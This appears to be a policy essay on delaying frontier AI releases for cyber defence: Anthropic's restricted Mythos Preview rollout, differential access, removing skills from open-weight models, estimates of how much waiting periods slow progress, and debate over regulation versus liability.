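A laboratory may have reason to withhold a model because of what its own evaluators find or because repairs elsewhere are slow. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once suppliers have fixed them and users have installed the fixes. Anthropic acted on this reasoning in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Such a delay can help for some months, long enough to install many patches but too short to pass most laws. Its value depends on how defenders use the time and how soon attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

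### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic writes in the system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that a large increase in capabilities led it not to make the model generally available. Only partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Willison (2026) quotes the reasons Anthropic gave on 7 April. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic also expected that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", so restricting access could give defenders only a head start.

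Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits could pay for AI to search for flaws or write patches, but not for maintainers' time to review them. Maintainers soon fell far behind Anthropic's reports, so putting a larger share of the money into donations would probably have led to more repairs.

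Anthropic widened access to Mythos in June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to receive it. The next day Anthropic added about 150 organisations in fields such as power, healthcare and communications, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* adds that each one had to meet security requirements first.

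On 9 June, 63 days after the first announcement, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. The newest partners therefore had at most a week with Mythos Preview before then. But Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the release did not give attackers the same abilities, because Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in a second version, Mythos 5, for users who already had access to Mythos Preview. It has kept the two tiers since, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* still warns that releasing models this capable to the public carries risks.

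The slowness of defenders helps explain why Anthropic began the wait, but the timing suggests that the company ended it because it had better safeguards, not because defenders had caught up. In April, according to Axios, Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient. By late May, maintainers had patched only about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

### Who should get early access?

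Security researchers use the term "differential access" for giving defenders a capability earlier than everyone else, or in a stronger form. The argument for it is that refusing everyone access may not stop attackers, who could steal a powerful model, build their own or use an open-weight model that is slightly behind. Defenders without access will then face AI-assisted attacks before they have used AI to find flaws in their own systems. A developer that considers only how criminals might misuse a model will overlook this risk.

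Restrictions should be stricter for more dangerous capabilities. A developer can offer weak capabilities to everyone, limit riskier ones to users whose identity it has checked, and reserve the most dangerous for a few closely supervised organisations. Project Glasswing began near the strict end of this range, though 200 organisations are already a lot to supervise.

The choice of which defenders get early access matters as much as the timing. Suppose 1,000 organisations use the same program, and 50 of them have staff who could use an advanced model well. Giving those 50 access protects at most 50 organisations directly. If the program's supplier instead uses the model to find and patch a flaw, and 60% of users install the patch before attackers have a similar model, early access protects 600. This is a reason to start with software suppliers, cloud companies and the maintainers of widely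 used code, which are mostly the organisations Anthropic chose first.

In this example, 400 organisations remain exposed, and they may be worse off than before, since attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. Many of them will have weak security. A small school with no list of its servers and nobody to read an AI's findings would gain little even from direct access to Mythos Preview, because it already has patches it has not installed. It would gain more from a hosting company that installs its updates, or from a specialist firm that tests its systems and fixes what it finds. Governments and AI developers could pay for such services.

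Withholding the model itself from poorly secured organisations is still reasonable, since attackers could steal their access. Each additional user also makes a leak more likely, as with an embargo. But restrictions can also shut out capable defenders, as Hugging Face found in July before it switched to an open-weight model.

### Removing a skill from an open-weight model

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who uses the model, so differential access is not an option. But it can try to make the model worse at cyberattacks first. Moonshot, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November 2026. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

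The removal therefore erased 9.5 of the 57.5 points Kimi had gained, or about a sixth. That is a modest reduction for a model that led the open-weight field in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Many skills useful for attacks are also ordinary programming skills, which Moonshot's customers want. Someone with the weights and suitable data could also try to train the missing skill back in. A cut large enough to stop attackers would also make the model less useful to defenders such as Hugging Face.

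Removal does have one advantage over refusals, in that users can sometimes talk a model out of refusing but cannot get it to share knowledge it never learned. For open-weight models, even a small reduction may be worthwhile because the developer cannot add safeguards to the copies after release.

### When a wait helps

A wait reduces exposure only if it leaves users time to install fixes before attackers have a similar model:

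**time to install = max(0, min(length of wait, time until attackers have a similar model) − time to find and fix the flaws)**

Suppose a developer withholds a model for 90 days, a similar open-weight model appears after 60, and suppliers need 20 days to find flaws and release patches. Users then have 60 − 20 = 40 days to install the patches before attackers have the open-weight model. Extending the wait to 120 days would not give users more time, because attackers would still have that model on day 60. If suppliers needed only 10 days, users would have 50.

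Earlier figures give a rough idea of how long a useful wait has to be. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and Verizon reported a median of 43 days to fully install fixes for flaws known to be exploited. The total is 57 days, just under the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. This estimate is optimistic because both figures leave out flaws that nobody finished fixing. Even at this pace, the fix for a flaw that Mythos Preview found in its second week would not have been fully installed before Fable 5's release. Two or three months is therefore a short wait even for software with an active supplier.

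Competitors limit how much of a head start a delayed release can give defenders. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. AISI's cyber tests suggested a similar gap between leading and open-weight models in 2025, and a narrower one since. Defenders may have half a year or more if other US companies also restrict their strongest models or give them good safeguards, but only a few months if one company does neither. Theft of the model's weights could end the head start at any time.

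Delaying a model's release gives institutions no head start against some attacks. The PaperCut operator used a DeepSeek model to break into hundreds of organisations, mostly by quickly using flaws that others had already exploited. Holding back a frontier model mainly delays what weaker models cannot yet do, such as finding difficult new flaws or getting through well-secured networks.

The wait also needs a clear end because, as with disclosure deadlines, suppliers who expect extensions have less reason to hurry. A developer could announce at the start that it will release the model after 90 days, or sooner if suppliers have patched 80% of the serious flaws it reported. Outsiders could then see whether the wait had achieved anything.

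No single company can keep its lead long enough for every institution to get ready. The EU needed more than three years to adopt the AI Act, and some unsupported machines will never get a patch.

### Anthropic's new waits

In November 2026 Amodei announced two further delays at Anthropic and proposed a third for the whole industry:

- Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model, from November to January.
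- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.
- A law would require such a wait from all frontier developers, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it.

Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to protect its model weights better and to improve the next model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders cannot tell, though evaluators inside the company could.

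The two research waits are meant to slow the loop in which AI helps build better AI. They would not stop a company from selling a new model in the meantime, so they give defenders time only by delaying later models.

### How six weeks becomes three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group simulates AI progress with and without a given measure and compares when certain capabilities arrive. It reports medians because the results vary widely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the model probably underestimates slightly how long the capabilities will be postponed.

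The estimate is so low because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. Researchers can still run experiments and improve their methods with the models they already have. They lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them:

**days lost = days without the new model × (1 − present speed / speed with the new model)**

According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR's estimates imply that AI already makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Suppose that the next model would raise this to 1.8 times:

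**42 × (1 − 1.7 / 1.8) ≈ 2.3 days**

This calculation is much simpler than the group's own, and the 1.8 is invented to show how a result of this size can arise. If the next model instead raised the speed from 1.7 to 2 times, the same six weeks would cause a delay of 6.3 days.

A wait that applies to every new model has a larger effect, because the losses add up. If ten models in a row each wait 60 days, and research is 20% slower without each new one, the total loss is 10 × 60 × 0.2 = 120 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar answer using the AI Futures Project's model. They also say the delay is so small because research continues with an earlier model that is only slightly behind.

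A limit on computing power would slow research more directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that a company use at most 15% of its computing power to make models more capable. In the paper's example of a company's accounts, the current share is 64%.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
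| 14-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
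| 15% cap on computing power from January 2027 | Rapid self-accelerating AI progress | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". Of these measures, only the cap comes close to gaining that much time. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps about as good as deployment lags or slightly better, and would combine the two if it were politically feasible. A cap slows research immediately, while a deployment lag matters more as AI does more of the research.

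All these estimates come from one family of models, and the people who built it expect AI to automate AI research during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it down. If AI contributes less to research than they think, waiting to use a new AI model will delay progress even less. But progress would also be slower to begin with, so institutions would have more time even without waiting.

Anthropic's next model may arrive up to six weeks later than planned. Unless a competitor releases a similar model first, defenders could gain all of that time, not just 2 to 3 days, and six weeks is long enough to install a month's patches. The delay does little, however, to postpone the more distant point at which AI becomes far more dangerous.

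### Can the United States afford to wait?

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause and an attempt at an international agreement. If progress must be slowed for years to be safe, a 90-day wait is useful mainly as practice for a longer one.

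Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that months are the wrong measure of the US lead over China in AI. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and as AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly determines how fast research goes. On this view, the United States could slow down and still stay ahead. That may be true, but it would not help a hospital facing an attacker with an open-weight model, because the attacker only needs a model that is good enough, whichever country is ahead.

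### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses now use. If compliance cost $5 million a year, for instance, it would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $10 million.

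The objection is stronger against audits than against the waiting period. Amodei's wait would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones, so the maker of a small custom model would not have to wait. The burden would fall mainly on the leading companies, including Anthropic. A law could also exempt small developers from audits, but then some small models that anyone can download and alter, which worry safety advocates, could go unaudited.

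*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. Developers would then decide for themselves when a model was safe enough, and pay if they were wrong. The EU's strict liability rules are due to start on 9 December 2026. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him and agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

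An advantage of liability is that no official has to approve each release. But a court acts after the damage, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. It may also be hard to prove which model an attacker used. Liability therefore suits frequent, limited harms better than rare and very large ones.

### Is response latency the bottleneck?

The case for waiting depends on the assumption that capable models are dangerous to release because institutions respond slowly. Four other explanations fit much of the same evidence, and each would require a different remedy.

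| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Response latency | Patching speeds up when managers shorten approvals and change windows, with the same staff and the same number of flaws |
| Throughput | Repairs take longer as findings increase, and speed up when an organisation adds people or automated review |
| Weak incentives | Organisations patch faster after new fines, liability or insurance terms, without new staff or tools |
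| Unsupported systems | Most of the damage occurs on systems that have no patch, whatever the deadline |
| Model safeguards | Attacks decline when developers improve their safeguards, although patching is no faster |

A backlog slows every repair, so one way to separate latency from throughput is to look at urgent patches in organisations without one. If those patches still take weeks, more staff would not help much. Limited throughput better explains slow repairs by volunteer maintainers, whose weekly output of fixes barely changed while Anthropic's reports rose sixfold.

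The PHP maintainers delayed the repair for two years, then finished it within 71 days of seeing proof of the danger, which suggests that weak incentives caused the delay. But they would probably not have finished so quickly if they had faced 20 such emergencies at once, so stronger incentives help only while an organisation has capacity to spare.

CISA's new deadlines for federal agencies could help test several of these explanations together. If agencies patch much faster with the same staff, rules and priorities mostly explain their earlier pace. If they fix urgent flaws in three days while less urgent ones pile up, they lack the capacity to keep up. If they keep missing deadlines on the same old machines, the obstacle is unsupported equipment. CISA would need to publish times for each type of flaw and system, because an overall average could hide all three results.

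Delaying a model's release helps the owners of unsupported systems, such as servers that run discontinued versions of PHP, only if they use the time to replace or disconnect those systems. If most AI-assisted break-ins turned out to involve such systems, paying for replacements would do more good than delaying the release.

The developers' own decisions suggest that release should depend on safeguards. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe that their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, according to VandeHei and Allen. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that laboratories should prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. The developers are not waiting for hospitals or software suppliers to patch faster in any of these cases.

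Safeguards on closed models work only against attackers who need those models. If most AI-assisted attacks used open-weight models, stricter safeguards at Anthropic or OpenAI would prevent few of them, and faster repair would matter more. If attackers mostly tricked closed models into helping, better safeguards could do more than a longer delay before release. Investigators sometimes know which model an attacker used, as they did in the PaperCut case, and could report it routinely.
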